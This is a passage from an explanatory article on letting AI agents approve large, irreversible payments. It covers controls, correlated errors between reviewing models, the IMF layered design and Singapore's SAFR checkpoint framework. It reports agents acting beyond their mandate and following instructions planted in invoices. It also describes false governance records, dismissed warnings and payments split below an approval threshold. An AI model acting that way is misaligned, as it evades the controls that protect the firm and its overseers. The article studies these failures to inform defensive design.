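# Fully automated approval of high-value financial transactions by AI

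## How high-value payments are approved and what full automation would change

Approval of a payment is fully automated when a firm's systems release the money without a person deciding on that individual payment. Companies and banks already handle most small payments this way. A high-value payment is one large enough that the firm's own rules require extra approval, usually from a person. There is no single legal threshold, so a small manufacturer may set its own at 50,000 dollars and a multinational may set it at several million.

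An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that plans steps and acts through software tools. It can read an invoice, look up the supplier, fill in a payment instruction and pass it on. People disagree about whether an AI system should also be able to give final approval when the sum is large and the payment cannot be reversed.

Suppose a company must pay a supplier 12 million dollars, and the supplier's bank details have just changed. Under the company's rules, a human approver must sign off on each payment above 5 million dollars before it goes out. The supplier may have changed banks, or a fraudster may have written to the accounts department in the supplier's name. The two cases can look identical on the company's screen.

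### From instruction to finality

The first step is initiation. An accounts clerk compares the invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record, then creates a payment instruction with the payee, account number, amount and date. Someone other than the clerk decides whether to approve the instruction. Before or during this approval step, compliance screening software checks the names in the instruction against sanctions lists, which name the people and organisations that firms are forbidden by law to pay. The software also looks for signs of fraud or money laundering.

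Release means sending the approved instruction into the payment system. A company does this through its bank, which confirms that the instruction came from an authorised user, screens the payment again and checks that the account holds enough money.

The next step is settlement, in which money moves between the two banks. The 12 million dollar payment is too large for the main American instant-payment systems, FedNow and RTP, which are limited to 10 million dollars per transaction, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Turn $5.3 Million Wires Into Strategic Assets*. The company's bank would probably use Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large and urgent transfers, where the average payment in 2025 was 5.3 million dollars. By sending an order through Fedwire, the bank authorises its Federal Reserve Bank to debit its account there. If the Reserve Bank accepts the order, the supplier's bank receives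 a credit for the same amount. The Federal Reserve processes each order separately, as it arrives.

At that point the payment is final, and nobody can revoke it. The Federal Reserve's *Fedwire Funds Services* describes the transfers as "immediate, final, and irrevocable once processed". Under Regulation J, the federal rule that governs Fedwire, a Reserve Bank has paid the receiving bank when it credits that bank's account or sends it the payment order, whichever happens first (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014).

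Finality is useful to almost everyone involved in a payment. A supplier can ship goods once a payment is final, and a bank can lend out or pass on money it knows it won't have to return. But a company that pays the wrong account cannot recall the payment. It can only ask the receiving bank to return the money or go to court. Every check meant to prevent a loss therefore has to happen before the payment is released.

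### Two people and a table of limits

The oldest of those checks is the maker-checker rule, also called dual control or four eyes, which bars whoever creates a payment from approving it. Under this rule, a dishonest clerk needs an accomplice or a careless colleague to steal, and an honest mistake, such as an extra zero, has to get past two people. Payment software enforces the rule by refusing an approval from the user who created the payment.

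The protection depends on the two people being independent. It weakens if they share a password, if the checker works for the maker and is afraid to object, or if the checker looks only at the figures the maker entered. In the 12 million dollar case, an approver who compares the instruction with the company's supplier record will find that the account numbers match, because someone has already entered the new details there. To verify those details, the approver has to use a source outside the record, for instance by calling the supplier on a telephone number the company held before the change. How often approvers make such checks, and how much they catch, are empirical questions.

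A table of approval limits lists bands of payment amounts and the rank of the person who may approve payments in each band. The top bands often require two signatures. Firms commonly add conditions unrelated to size, such as whether the payment is the first to a new payee or is going to an unusual country. A clerk could try to avoid a 5 million dollar limit by splitting a 12 million dollar debt into three payments of 4 million dollars, so careful firms add up all payments to the same supplier within a set period and apply the limit to the total.

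The approval threshold is the amount above which, or the condition under which, the firm requires a human approver. In the example, the threshold is 5 million dollars, so the payment of 12 million dollars waits until a person decides whether to approve it.

### Rules, predictive models and agents

Software has helped make payment decisions since the 1980s, when American Express's Authorizer's Assistant applied if-then rules to credit authorisations (Davidovic and Tourpe, *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, International Monetary Fund note, 2026). Payment control still relies mainly on fixed rules of this type. A rule check passes, refuses or escalates a proposed payment. For example, it might refuse a payment if the payee is on the sanctions list and escalate one if the amount exceeds 5 million dollars. The same input always gives the same result, and an auditor can read the rule that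 produced it.

Predictive models arrived in the 1990s with products such as Falcon Fraud Manager, which used neural networks to estimate the risk of fraud. A model of this kind learns from past transactions and returns a score, and the firm chooses a cut-off and stops the payments that score above it. A large payment to a recently changed account would probably score high, even if the supplier is honest, because fraudsters have often used that pattern.

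An AI agent starts from a goal, such as paying this month's invoices on time and at the lowest cost, and works out the steps. Its language model generates text by sampling from probabilities, so the same request can lead to different outputs. Engineers can reduce the randomness, but Davidovic and Tourpe point out that this does not guarantee a reproducible result for each transaction, which they consider necessary for authorising and settling payments.

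Davidovic and Tourpe propose dividing the work into three layers. In the top layer, agents interpret what the user wants and propose a payment. A middle layer of fixed rules checks the proposal against the agent's mandate, which sets written limits on the purposes, payees, amounts and period for which it may act. A proposal that fails is rejected or returned to the agent for revision. The bottom layer settles the payments that pass, without reinterpreting them. Davidovic and Tourpe present this as a design principle and say clearly that many existing systems are not built this way.

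The phrase "approval by AI" is ambiguous. In the layered design, the agent only proposes payments, and fixed rules approve them. A firm could instead let a model read the invoice, the letter about the new bank details and the supplier's history, and decide whether to approve the payment. Both arrangements are fully automated, since no person decides on the transaction, but they have different weaknesses. Fixed rules can detect that the bank details have changed and require a recorded confirmation, but they cannot judge whether the confirmation is honest. A model can weigh such evidence, but it can also misjudge it or accept a well-made forgery.

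### Where the person stands

Discussions of automation distinguish three positions for people:

- Human-in-the-loop: a person approves each item. The company in the example works this way above 5 million dollars.
- Human-on-the-loop: the system proceeds by itself, and a person watches and intervenes by exception.
- Human-in-command: a person sets the limits within which the system works, and can tighten them or switch the system off.

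Fully automated approval takes the person out of the loop for individual payments, but it can leave people on the loop and in command. Finality limits what the person on the loop can do. A supervisor who notices a strange payment one minute after Fedwire has processed it can stop later payments but cannot cancel the one already processed. For supervision to be effective, a firm has to hold payments in a queue long enough for someone to react, which gives up some of the speed it wanted from automation.

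Firms have long let small payments go through without a person approving each one. Straight-through processing, in which a payment runs from instruction to settlement without manual handling, is routine for payroll, subscriptions and ordinary supplier bills. The ACH Network is the main US system for batches of bank transfers. Nacha (2026), which runs it, reported that American businesses used it to make close to 8.1 billion payments to each other in 2025. That is more than 30 million each banking day. When a person does sign, they often approve a whole file of payments at once rather than deciding on each one.

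Transfers above 1 million dollars made up about 10 percent of the daily number on Fedwire and close to 98 percent of the value, according to a 2021 Federal Reserve paper. The median payment was near 30,000 dollars. If a bank with those proportions automated everything below 1 million dollars, its staff would have about nine in ten fewer payments to approve but would still review nearly all the money. The dispute therefore concerns the large, unusual and irreversible payments, because automating them would save only a modest amount of labour and one error can cost more than the savings.

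The boundary between automated and human approval is moving. Instant payments become final within seconds, even at night when approvers are asleep. They are also getting larger. The average FedNow payment rose from $25,376 in 2024 to $101,435 in 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *FedNow® Service Volume and Value Statistics* (2026).

For the 12 million dollar payment, full automation would leave screening, settlement and finality as they are. It would remove the wait for an approver, and with it the last chance for a person to phone the supplier. Maker-checker would also need a substitute. If one AI system creates the payment and a copy of the same system checks it, the check may not be independent, because both copies may misread the same forged letter. Responsibility would shift from the person who approves a payment to the person who writes the limits. A finance director could make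 the change without new technology, by replacing "5 million" with "20 million" in the table of approval limits.

### Practice in late 2026

Banks mostly use their own AI agents to check and prepare work. UOB, a Singaporean bank, has 30 internal agents in use that help staff with customer checks, anti-money-laundering screening, fraud detection and customer service, its chief financial officer told The Business Times in November (*AI agents not something to be 'let loose' on customers' life savings*). BNY has an agent that validates payment instructions, according to PYMNTS's 2025 article *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

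Corporate treasuries, the departments that manage a company's cash, divide the work in a similar way. The commodity trader Centalion and the trade-finance platform Komgo (2026) announced an agent that prepares trade-finance transactions and leaves the decision to the treasury team. The companies report that it cut the time needed to issue an instrument by around 55 percent with every approval step still in place. If that figure is accurate, much of the delay came from preparation, and a firm can remove that delay without changing its approval process.

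Some products go further and let agents pay. Financial technology firms now offer company cards that agents can use to buy supplies and travel within spending limits, according to PYMNTS's *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card*. The Paypers' *Noah launches agentic finance platform with Catena* describes a platform from the British firm Noah and its partner Catena that lets agents pay suppliers under rules the agents cannot override. The platform stops any payment outside the rules and refers it to a person. These vendor announcements describe what the products can do, but do not establish that companies send 12 million dollars through them.

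JPMorgan and Hyundai Card, a South Korean card company, ran the most informative trial in November 2026. iProUP's *JPMorgan prueba agentes de IA que hacen pagos y cambian divisas* (2026) describes how it worked. Whenever the euro account of a fictitious Frankfurt subsidiary fell below 4.5 million euros, Hyundai Card's agent had to top it up with pounds from a London subsidiary. The agent compared quotes from three banks, two of them simulated, and could buy up to 800,000 euros. An agent at Kinexys, JPMorgan's blockchain platform, verified the Hyundai Card agent's identity and authority before carrying out the order. In one demonstration, the system blocked a transaction that would have taken the London balance below its minimum.

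Singh's *JPMorgan, Hyundai Card test AI agents that can execute forex deals* reported that payments within the limits went through automatically, while the system rejected the others or referred them to a person. No real money moved, and JPMorgan has given no date for a commercial service. The test also left out the difficulties of the 12 million dollar case, because the payments were between accounts of a single corporate group, so no outside party could send in new bank details, and Kinexys had built both agents. Wee Kee Toh of Kinexys said that the technology was not the biggest hurdle and pointed to accountability and control. CryptoPotato's *JP Morgan and Hyundai Card Tests AI-Powered Payments Without Humans*, citing CNBC, quoted him as saying, "You are going to draw a box around the agent". He gave the example of an agent with a limit of 5 million dollars, where the system would refuse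 any larger request outright.

Other banks describe the goal in similar terms. A joint white paper by Deutsche Bank and Ant Digital Technologies (2026) adopts the three-layer design and calls for "bounded agentic execution", in which an agent may propose a payment but may not extend its own authority. Such limits determine what happens to requests that fall outside them, but not how wide the limits should be or whether they should allow a payment of 12 million dollars to a new account.

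Banks have been much stricter with outside agents that customers use. Meta launched Muse, a personal AI assistant, in September 2026, and some customers began giving such tools their banking passwords. Several large institutions responded within weeks. The table draws on National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) and, for Bank of America, on The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026).

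| Institution | Date in 2026 | Position on outside agents |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 13 October | Does not let them act inside customer accounts; allows read-only data sharing through approved providers |
| Bank of America | 14 October | Limits their access to consumer deposits while it works out who is liable; wants a person to approve money leaving an account |
| Citigroup | 16 October | Does not let them log in or transact; allows limited read-only access |
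| Charles Schwab | 16 October | Blocks unauthorised agents that try to move client money; is developing connections for information only |
| Wells Fargo | 24 November (terms take effect) | No outright block; treats every transaction that an agent starts as authorised by the customer |

The banks cite security, which is a legitimate concern. An agent that logs in with a customer's password has the customer's permissions, and the bank cannot tell the two apart or keep a separate record of what the agent did. The problem is more serious for a company, because an agent that holds both the maker's and the checker's passwords can formally satisfy the maker-checker rule while doing both jobs itself.

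Banks could also lose money if agents move idle deposits into accounts that pay more. The Paypers reported an estimate that paying 3 percent on interest-free balances would cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo 47 billion dollars a year. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*, drawing on Reuters and Axios, found no confirmed reports that customers had lost money by the time the restrictions came in, although some agents had reportedly attempted actions beyond their instructions.

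These restrictions apply to third-party software operating in a customer's account. A company that gives its own agent a verified identity and a written mandate is in a different position. UOB's finance chief made the same distinction when he said that safeguards for outside agents lag behind those for a bank's internal agents.

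## How an AI system prepares and checks a payment, and where errors enter

An AI agent that prepares the 12 million dollar payment does roughly the same work as the accounts clerk, in smaller steps. Each step turns one kind of material into another. An error in an early step usually carries through the later ones unless a person or program checks the result against an outside source. The table shows a typical sequence, though products divide the work differently and a single model may perform several steps in one pass.

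| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Invoice, purchase order, delivery record, letters from the supplier | Separate fields: supplier name, invoice number, amount, currency, due date, account number |
| Identifying the payee | Supplier name, address, tax number | One entry in the company's supplier record |
| Fixing the amount and account | Invoice fields, credit notes, the supplier record | The sum to pay and the account to pay it into |
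| Proposing the payment | The results so far, the agent's goal and its mandate | A payment instruction with reasons |
| Review by a second model | The instruction, usually with the documents | Agreement, an objection or a risk score |
| Rule checks | The instruction, the company's limits and lists | Pass, refuse or escalate |

### From invoice to proposal

Many reading errors are mundane. European invoices often use a full stop to separate thousands, so an agent that mistakes it for a decimal point reads 12.000 euros as 12. Ordinary software catches many of these errors by adding up the invoice lines and comparing the total with the purchase order. International bank account numbers contain two check digits that reveal a single misread digit, but American account numbers have no standard check digit, so one misread digit can produce a valid-looking number that belongs to someone else.

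A language model can also invent a fact that appears in none of the documents. If an invoice lacks a purchase order number and the agent has to fill in every field, the model may supply a plausible number. Davidovic and Tourpe note that newer models do this less often than older ones but still do it. A firm can require the model to cite where in the document it found each field, and use simple software to confirm that the text is there. This check removes most invented facts, but it doesn't catch false statements that the model copied correctly.

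To identify the payee, the agent matches the name on the invoice to an entry in the supplier record. Large suppliers often appear several times, as a parent company, a national subsidiary and perhaps an old entry that nobody deleted. If the agent picks the wrong entry, the money goes to a real business that is not owed it.

Which account the agent pays depends on which source it treats as authoritative. A carefully designed agent takes the account number from the supplier record rather than the invoice, because anyone can fake an invoice. This protects the company only while the record is correct, and in the 12 million dollar case it no longer is.

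Documents can also contain planted instructions. A language model receives its instructions and the documents it works on as one stream of text, and it has no reliable way to tell them apart. It can therefore follow a sentence inside an invoice as if the company had written it. Davidovic and Tourpe count these attacks, known as prompt injection, among the main dangers of letting many agents trigger payments. Firms can limit the damage by ensuring that an agent that reads outside letters has no tool for editing the supplier record or releasing money. The forged letter about new bank details can work without planted instructions, because its false claim can mislead a clerk as easily as a model.

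Some errors come from the goal rather than the documents. An agent told to pay invoices at the lowest cost may pay early to collect every discount and leave too little cash for wages. Davidovic and Tourpe warn that agents may misinterpret what a user wants, or drift from the original objective over time. Ravi Menon, a former head of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, advised users to give an agent the purpose of a command as well as the target. He said that agents "do not always know when an instruction no longer makes sense" (The Business Times, *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*, 2026). For example, a standing order to pay a supplier on the due date stops making sense once a fraudster is writing in the supplier's name, but the agent cannot learn this from the order itself.

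Finally, an agent may act outside its mandate, for example by paying a supplier it has no authority to pay or changing the supplier record to clear a mismatch. Gulf News' report on the American banks' restrictions mentioned such attempts by outside agents. Banks have trouble recognising these cases. In a speech on 19 November, MAS managing director Chia Der Jiun said that a bank does not know whether a customer's agent "is transacting within its mandate and instructions", as reported in The Straits Times' *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details*.

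### Test results on financial tasks

Agents have done well in tests where the inputs were clean. Davidovic and Tourpe cite 2025 research by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, in which generative models managed a bank's cash in a large-value payment system. Without specialised training, the models kept a precautionary buffer, sent urgent payments first and weighed the cost of holding cash against the cost of delay.

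Like the JPMorgan and Hyundai Card trial, the BIS research did not test the hardest part of the $12 million case, which was judging whether a letter was genuine or an account belonged to the right company. The models had to decide when to send payments. The results support using agents to time and route payments that someone has already found to be valid, but they provide little evidence about whether an agent can establish validity.

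Industry pilots in Singapore are more like ordinary company payments. Under a framework described below, agents in payments and treasury carry out routine transactions within set mandates, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*. Fintech News Singapore lists examples from Mastercard, Visa, Ant International, Circle, OCBC with Bank of Singapore, and Manulife. Neither source gives the rate of wrong payments, which a finance director would need before raising a limit.

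### Why a second model is not automatically a second pair of eyes

A company can give the proposal to a second model for review and release the payment only if both models accept it. This resembles the maker-checker rule and, like that rule, helps only if the reviewer catches errors that the first model missed.

Let p1 be the share of cases in which the first model is wrong and p2 the share in which the second is wrong. Let r be the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors have nothing to do with each other and 1 if both models fail on exactly the same cases. Then:

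P(both wrong) = p1 p2 + r √(p1(1 − p1) p2(1 − p2))

The first term is the chance that both models are wrong if their errors are unrelated. The second term is the covariance, the amount by which correlation between the errors raises that chance. If each model is scored 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right, the standard deviation of its score is √(p(1 − p)), and the covariance is the product of the two standard deviations and the correlation.

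Suppose each model is wrong in 1 percent of cases, or 100 in 10,000. If r is 0, both are wrong in 1 case in 10,000, so adding the second model removes 99 percent of the errors a single model would make. If r is 0.5, both are wrong in about 50 cases in 10,000, so the second model removes only about half.

When the first model and the reviewing model have the same error rate p, and their errors have correlation r, the chance that the reviewer is wrong on a case the first model got wrong is p + r(1 − p). If p is 1 percent and r is 0.5, that chance is about 50 percent, so a reviewer that is right in 99 percent of all cases would still miss about half of the first model's errors.

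A reviewer that is weaker than the model it checks can fail to catch any of that model's errors. If the first model is wrong in 1 percent of cases and the reviewer in 5 percent, r cannot exceed about 0.44. At that value, the reviewer is also wrong in every case where the first model is wrong.

Correlation between two models' errors has the benefit of reducing false alarms. If each model wrongly rejects 1 percent of good payments, two unrelated models together hold up almost 2 percent of them. At r = 0.5 they hold up about 1.5 percent, because they often reject the same payments. A company that tests a pair of models mainly on genuine invoices could mistake the lower number of false alarms for a sign of quality, when it partly reflects a tendency to miss the same bad payments.

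Several research groups have measured r for language models, though not on payments. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 items from each of three language datasets. For most items, a model had to decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their majority answer counted as correct. On the main dataset, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.391 and ranged from 0.161 to 0.603 across pairs.

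All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items in that dataset. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. The models gave unanimous answers on 319 items, and about 9 percent of those answers were wrong. Question difficulty explains only a little of this, since the correlation between the models' errors dropped to 0.06 when Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items of similar difficulty. The shared errors also persisted when he changed the prompts, altered the randomness setting or had the models reason step by step, so rerunning the same check with different wording is a poor substitute for a new checker.

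Kohli converts the correlation into a number of effective votes with a formula from survey statistics, k / (1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of models and r is their average correlation. At a correlation of 0.391, nine models are equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and two models to 1.44. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the total above about 2.6.

Other measurements vary, but none is close to zero. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, found an average of 0.53 between models of the same family and 0.34 between models of different families. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges had an average correlation of 0.206, making them equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. Two judges in that study that differed only in their random training seed had correlations between 0.36 and 0.39.

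The next table applies these correlations to two payment models that are each wrong in 1 percent of cases.

| Source of the correlation | r | Both wrong, per 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | 0 | 1 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, average of ten judges | 0.206 | 21 |
| *SynthAVE*, different families | 0.34 | 35 |
| Kohli, average of nine models | 0.391 | 40 |
| *SynthAVE*, same family | 0.53 | 53 |

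These numbers are illustrations rather than forecasts, because Kohli's models were wrong on 28 to 36 percent of the items in the main dataset, and the correlation could be higher or lower among the rare errors of a good payment system. The range still suggests that a second model is worth having, but that it adds much less than multiplying the two error rates would imply. Choosing a reviewer from another model family helps by about a third, based on the *SynthAVE* figures.

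Researchers disagree about how much a panel of models helps. In Kohli's tests, the best single model matched or beat the majority vote of all nine. The *SynthAVE* panel did better than any of its members, even though its 21 configurations were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. A panel can therefore improve accuracy even when its size makes its answer look more certain than it is.

Better models may not solve the problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong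 answers. This agreement rate cannot be used as r in the formula, but the finding suggests that r could rise as models improve. If better models halved both error rates from 1 to 0.5 percent while r rose from 0.4 to 0.6, the joint error rate would fall by only about a quarter.

Kim and colleagues also had some models grade the answers of others. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given it too. A payment reviewer that misreads something the same way as the agent will approve the proposal for the same reason. In another test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, a task closer to office paperwork. Typical models from different companies deviated from human ratings in similar ways, with a correlation of about 0.65, though human ratings of résumés are subjective.

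A payment reviewer usually has less independence than the models in these experiments, which answered without seeing each other's work. The reviewer sees the first model's proposal and reasons, and a fluent explanation may sway it. It also reads the same documents. If a forged letter misleads both models, switching to a reviewer from another developer does not supply the information needed to expose the forgery. A company could get a more useful check from a reviewer that never receives the letter and works from different evidence, such as the supplier's payment history and the bank details on record a year ago. Similarly, Menon advises against running every big decision through a single model, but the source of the information probably matters as much as the number of models.

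### What rule checks can establish

A rule check compares fields in the proposed payment with limits, lists and records outside the model. Some checks test whether the agent has authority to make this kind of payment, to this payee, for this amount and in this period. Others concern money, such as the limit for one payment, the total paid to a supplier within a week, the remaining budget and the account balance.

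Checks on the parties compare names with sanctions lists and with the company's list of approved suppliers. Sanctions software has to allow for spelling variants, so it often stops payments involving innocent people and firms with similar names. Matching checks compare the invoice with the order and the delivery record. A duplicate check searches past payments for the same supplier, invoice number and amount. The simplest version misses a second copy of an invoice if the copy's number has one extra character, and a looser version will stop some regular monthly bills. Change checks look for a new payee or recently altered bank details.

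Depending on the setting, a failed check triggers either a hard block, which the user cannot override, or a soft warning, which the user can dismiss. Firms designed many soft warnings on the assumption that a person would stop and think. An agent that can dismiss a warning may treat it as one more step towards finishing the task, so a company that automates payments has to reconsider which warnings should become blocks or go to a person. A refused proposal may also return to the agent, which can revise it and try again.

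Rule checks do not misread or invent information, but they can give wrong results when the fields they receive are wrong or incomplete. A sanctions check tests the name in the payment instruction and cannot establish who controls the account. If the agent has classified a loan repayment as a purchase of goods, the software will apply the rules for purchases instead of those for loan repayments.

### The IMF's three layers

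In their International Monetary Fund note, Davidovic and Tourpe propose separate layers for intent, authorisation and settlement. Every step up to the payment proposal belongs to the top layer, where agents use common technical standards such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects a model to outside data and tools.

The middle layer centers on a mandate that the user signs digitally, so that software can verify who authorized the agent and within what limits. The Agent Payments Protocol is one standard for such mandates. Sanctions screening, fraud filters and limits on the number and frequency of payments operate alongside the mandate.

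The middle layer uses predictive models for fraud and money laundering as well as fixed rules. Davidovic and Tourpe allow the models' scores to inform a decision as long as a fixed rule makes it. The rule then gives the same result for the same inputs, but the score may still be wrong. They also point out that people choose the limits and lists, so a fixed rule is only as good as the policy behind it.

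The layers' main benefit in this pipeline is containing certain errors. An agent misled by a planted instruction to pay an unknown company can propose the payment, but it cannot make the middle layer accept a payee outside the mandate. The layers give much less protection when the false information fits the mandate. Davidovic and Tourpe also recommend human approval for high-value transactions.

### SAFR's checkpoints

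Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR) describes the control step in more detail. MAS published the framework with banks and technology firms on 3 July 2026 as an industry reference, not regulatory guidance (Baker McKenzie, 2026). It places a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. Existing controls mostly operate before deployment, when banks test a model, or after payment, when auditors examine transactions.

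Under SAFR, an agent has to submit a record, called a governance envelope, before it acts. In it, the agent states what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. For the supplier payment, the record would contain the amount, payee and account, followed by the documents the agent retrieved and the checks it performed. Four components then use the record.

The agent identity component first checks the agent against a register of known agents. This stops unknown programs and programs that impersonate the company's agent, but it cannot detect when a genuine agent has read a forged letter.

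The controls repository holds the rules that apply to the action, which come from law, company policy, product terms and the user's mandate. Boksic (2026) writes in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* that the framework separates general controls, such as exposure limits, from controls specific to AI, such as tests of the quality of the agent's evidence. The general controls are fixed rules, while many of the AI-specific ones give a probability. SAFR is more permissive here than the IMF design because it allows uncertain judgements in the checkpoint itself. These judgements could help with a suspicious letter, which no fixed rule can assess, but if a language model makes them, correlated errors would again be a problem.

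The disposition engine applies the rules and then denies the action, escalates it to a person, executes it automatically, or "observes" it, which means the action goes ahead with a flag for monitoring. Boksic lists five factors that determine the outcome: whether the action is reversible, how much money is at stake, how badly a customer could suffer, how sensitive the matter is for regulators, and how unusual it is. Each institution decides how to weight them. The observe outcome has limited value for a Fedwire payment, because the money has already been sent by the time anyone reads the flag.

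The audit log records every decision in a form that nobody can alter unnoticed. Each entry includes the agent's record, the mandate, the rules applied, the outcome and the time each stage took. The log helps a company find out what went wrong and prevent another loss, but it cannot recover a payment already made.

Much depends on whether the agent's own record is true. Boksic reports that the SAFR paper acknowledges a weakness, since a skilled attacker could plant instructions that make an agent submit a false but consistent record. His employer, Treblle, sells software that monitors the connections between programs, so he has a commercial reason to stress the point, but he suggests a sensible remedy. A company can compare the agent's account with an independent log of the data the agent requested. Under SAFR, a company can install the checkpoint by having the agent produce the record itself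 or by having a gateway intercept the agent's outgoing requests. A gateway makes the checkpoint harder for an agent to bypass.

*MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading* (Tan, 2026) reported in October that MAS had released open-source software that firms can use to try out SAFR. In November, MAS announced a common "know your agent" protocol, through which a bank could learn whom an agent represents, what authority it has and how reliable it is. A planned test environment will cover corporate treasury, with the company setting the agent's mandate and the bank setting its own controls and terms for accepting each instruction, according to The Business Times' *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*. Both the company and the bank would then check the payment. The bank may know things about the receiving account that the company does not, but it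 normally has no copy of the supplier's letter.

### The 12 million dollar payment meets the checks

Suppose the company has abolished its $5 million threshold and lets the system release any payment that passes its checks. The invoice is genuine and the goods have arrived. A fraudster wrote the letter about the new bank details, and an employee has entered the new account in the supplier record.

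| Check | What the software compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent with the register of agents | Pass: it is the company's own agent |
| Mandate | Purpose, payee and amount with the agent's limits | Pass: an approved supplier and a permitted sum |
| Sanctions | The payee's name with the lists | Pass: the supplier is not on them |
| Budget | The amount with approved spending | Pass: the company planned for this bill |
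| Duplicate | The invoice with past payments | Pass: the company has not paid it before |
| Document match | The invoice with the order and the delivery record | Pass: all three agree |
| Account match | The account number with the supplier record | Pass: the record contains the new number |

Every check returns a correct result, but the money would still go to the fraudster. The debt is real, and only the account number is false. The one check on that number compares it with a supplier record already updated from the same letter. A second model checking the same files would also find that they agree. The record that the agent submits under SAFR would accurately state that the agent compared the account with the supplier record and found a match.

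A change check would do better because it would hold the payment until someone confirmed the new account, but its reliability would depend on what counts as confirmation. If the agent writes to the email address in the letter, the fraudster will confirm the details. If an employee can confirm by ticking a box, the rule can test only whether the box is ticked. Under a stronger rule, confirmation would have to come through contact details that the company held before the letter arrived and from a system that the agent cannot edit, both of which software can verify.

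SAFR's five factors also point towards caution. The payment is large, irreversible and unusual, so an institution that gave those factors much weight would escalate it. The framework would also allow an institution to execute the payment automatically if it cared mainly about whether the payment fell within the mandate.

Some evidence about the account exists outside the company. Banks in several countries offer a service that compares the payee's name with the name on the receiving account. This check would expose a fraudster who used an account in his own name, but it might miss one who had registered a company with a nearly identical name. A trial payment of one dollar shows that the account exists, but it does not show who owns it unless the real supplier confirms receipt through a known channel.

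A model might also detect warning signs in the letter, such as a slightly altered email domain or a request that arrives just before a large bill is due. These justify a closer look, but honest suppliers sometimes change banks at such times too, so the company has to confirm the change with the supplier. An automated call to the telephone number it had before the letter could do this just as well as a call from an employee, if the number is right and the person who answers knows the supplier's bank details.

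## How a compliance refusal changes what the model proposes next

When a rule check refuses a payment, many systems return a reason and let the agent use it to write a new proposal. This is the shortest form of compliance feedback, and it can repeat several times within one payment. Each refusal is added to the model's context, the text it works from, alongside the invoice, the mandate and the goal, while the model itself stays the same.

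### The loop

A typical loop has these steps:

1. The agent proposes a payment, with payee, account, amount, purpose and supporting documents.
2. The rule checks compare the proposal with the mandate, the limits and the lists.
3. If every check passes, the system releases the payment and the loop ends.
4. If a check fails, the system returns the failed rule and a reason.
5. The reason enters the model's context.
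6. The agent proposes again, and the loop returns to step 2. If the agent has used up its attempts, the system stops and calls a person.

*Environment Steering* (2026) describes a retry step in which the model, after a refusal, receives the failed constraint, advice specific to that rule, and the names of the data tables that should supply the corrected values. The model keeps its earlier work and revises only the rejected action. A fixed check then tests the new values and where they came from, and if they fail, the model receives another explanation.

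The wording of the reason for a refusal affects the model's next proposal because a language model's output depends on everything in its context. After "Purpose code missing," the model will probably supply a purpose code. After "Payments above 5 million dollars need a human approver," it may request an approver or propose a payment of less than 5 million dollars. Both are plausible continuations of the sentence, and the model can propose the smaller payment without planning to deceive anyone.

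### Repairs

Many refusals have innocent causes. An agent may have left out the code that states the purpose of a cross-border payment, or copied a supplier's trading name from the invoice where the bank requires the legal name. In either case, it can look up the right value and resubmit.

Tests on customer-service tasks suggest that agents often recover from a refusal. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports on agents that handled airline and retail requests through a gate that enforced fixed rules. The gate refused at least one action in 68 of 600 airline trials, and the agent still completed the task in 52 of those. In retail, agents completed the task in 108 of the 131 trials with a refusal. The most common cause of refusal was a skipped step, such as failing to ask the customer for confirmation. In some of the successful trials, the right outcome may have been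 to drop the request, so the share in which the agent corrected a refused action could be lower.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of explaining a refusal to the agent, using five models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters on similar customer-service tasks. Some agents learned only that their action had not gone through, while others also received the failed rule and a plain-language hint. The hints cut refused actions from 983 to 719 and raised recoveries from 34 to 48. Four of the five models completed more tasks with hints, but the largest completed fewer, 71.2 percent with hints and 75.9 percent without.

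Software can also repair a refused proposal without the model. Sankar and colleagues wrote a program that searches for a nearby proposal the rules would accept, and it found one for 88 of 252 refusals caused by wrong values. In their example, an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget, and the program reduces a proposed spend of 70 to 40. They allow this only if the task permits a smaller amount. Reducing the payment on a supplier's invoice would be a bad repair, because the agent would have to pay the rest separately. A company that uses automatic repair therefore has to list the fields that software may change, and should leave the amount and the account off the list.

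### Three payments of 4 million dollars

A repair corrects the proposal to match facts recorded elsewhere, while a workaround changes it to satisfy the rule's wording in a way that defeats the rule's purpose. The same edit can be either. For example, a new purpose code is a repair if the agent copied it from the contract, but a workaround if the agent chose it because the checks accept it.

Software can often distinguish them by tracing where the new value came from. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) presents a gate that accepts facts only from real tool results and the user's own messages, so an agent cannot satisfy it by asserting that the customer has approved.

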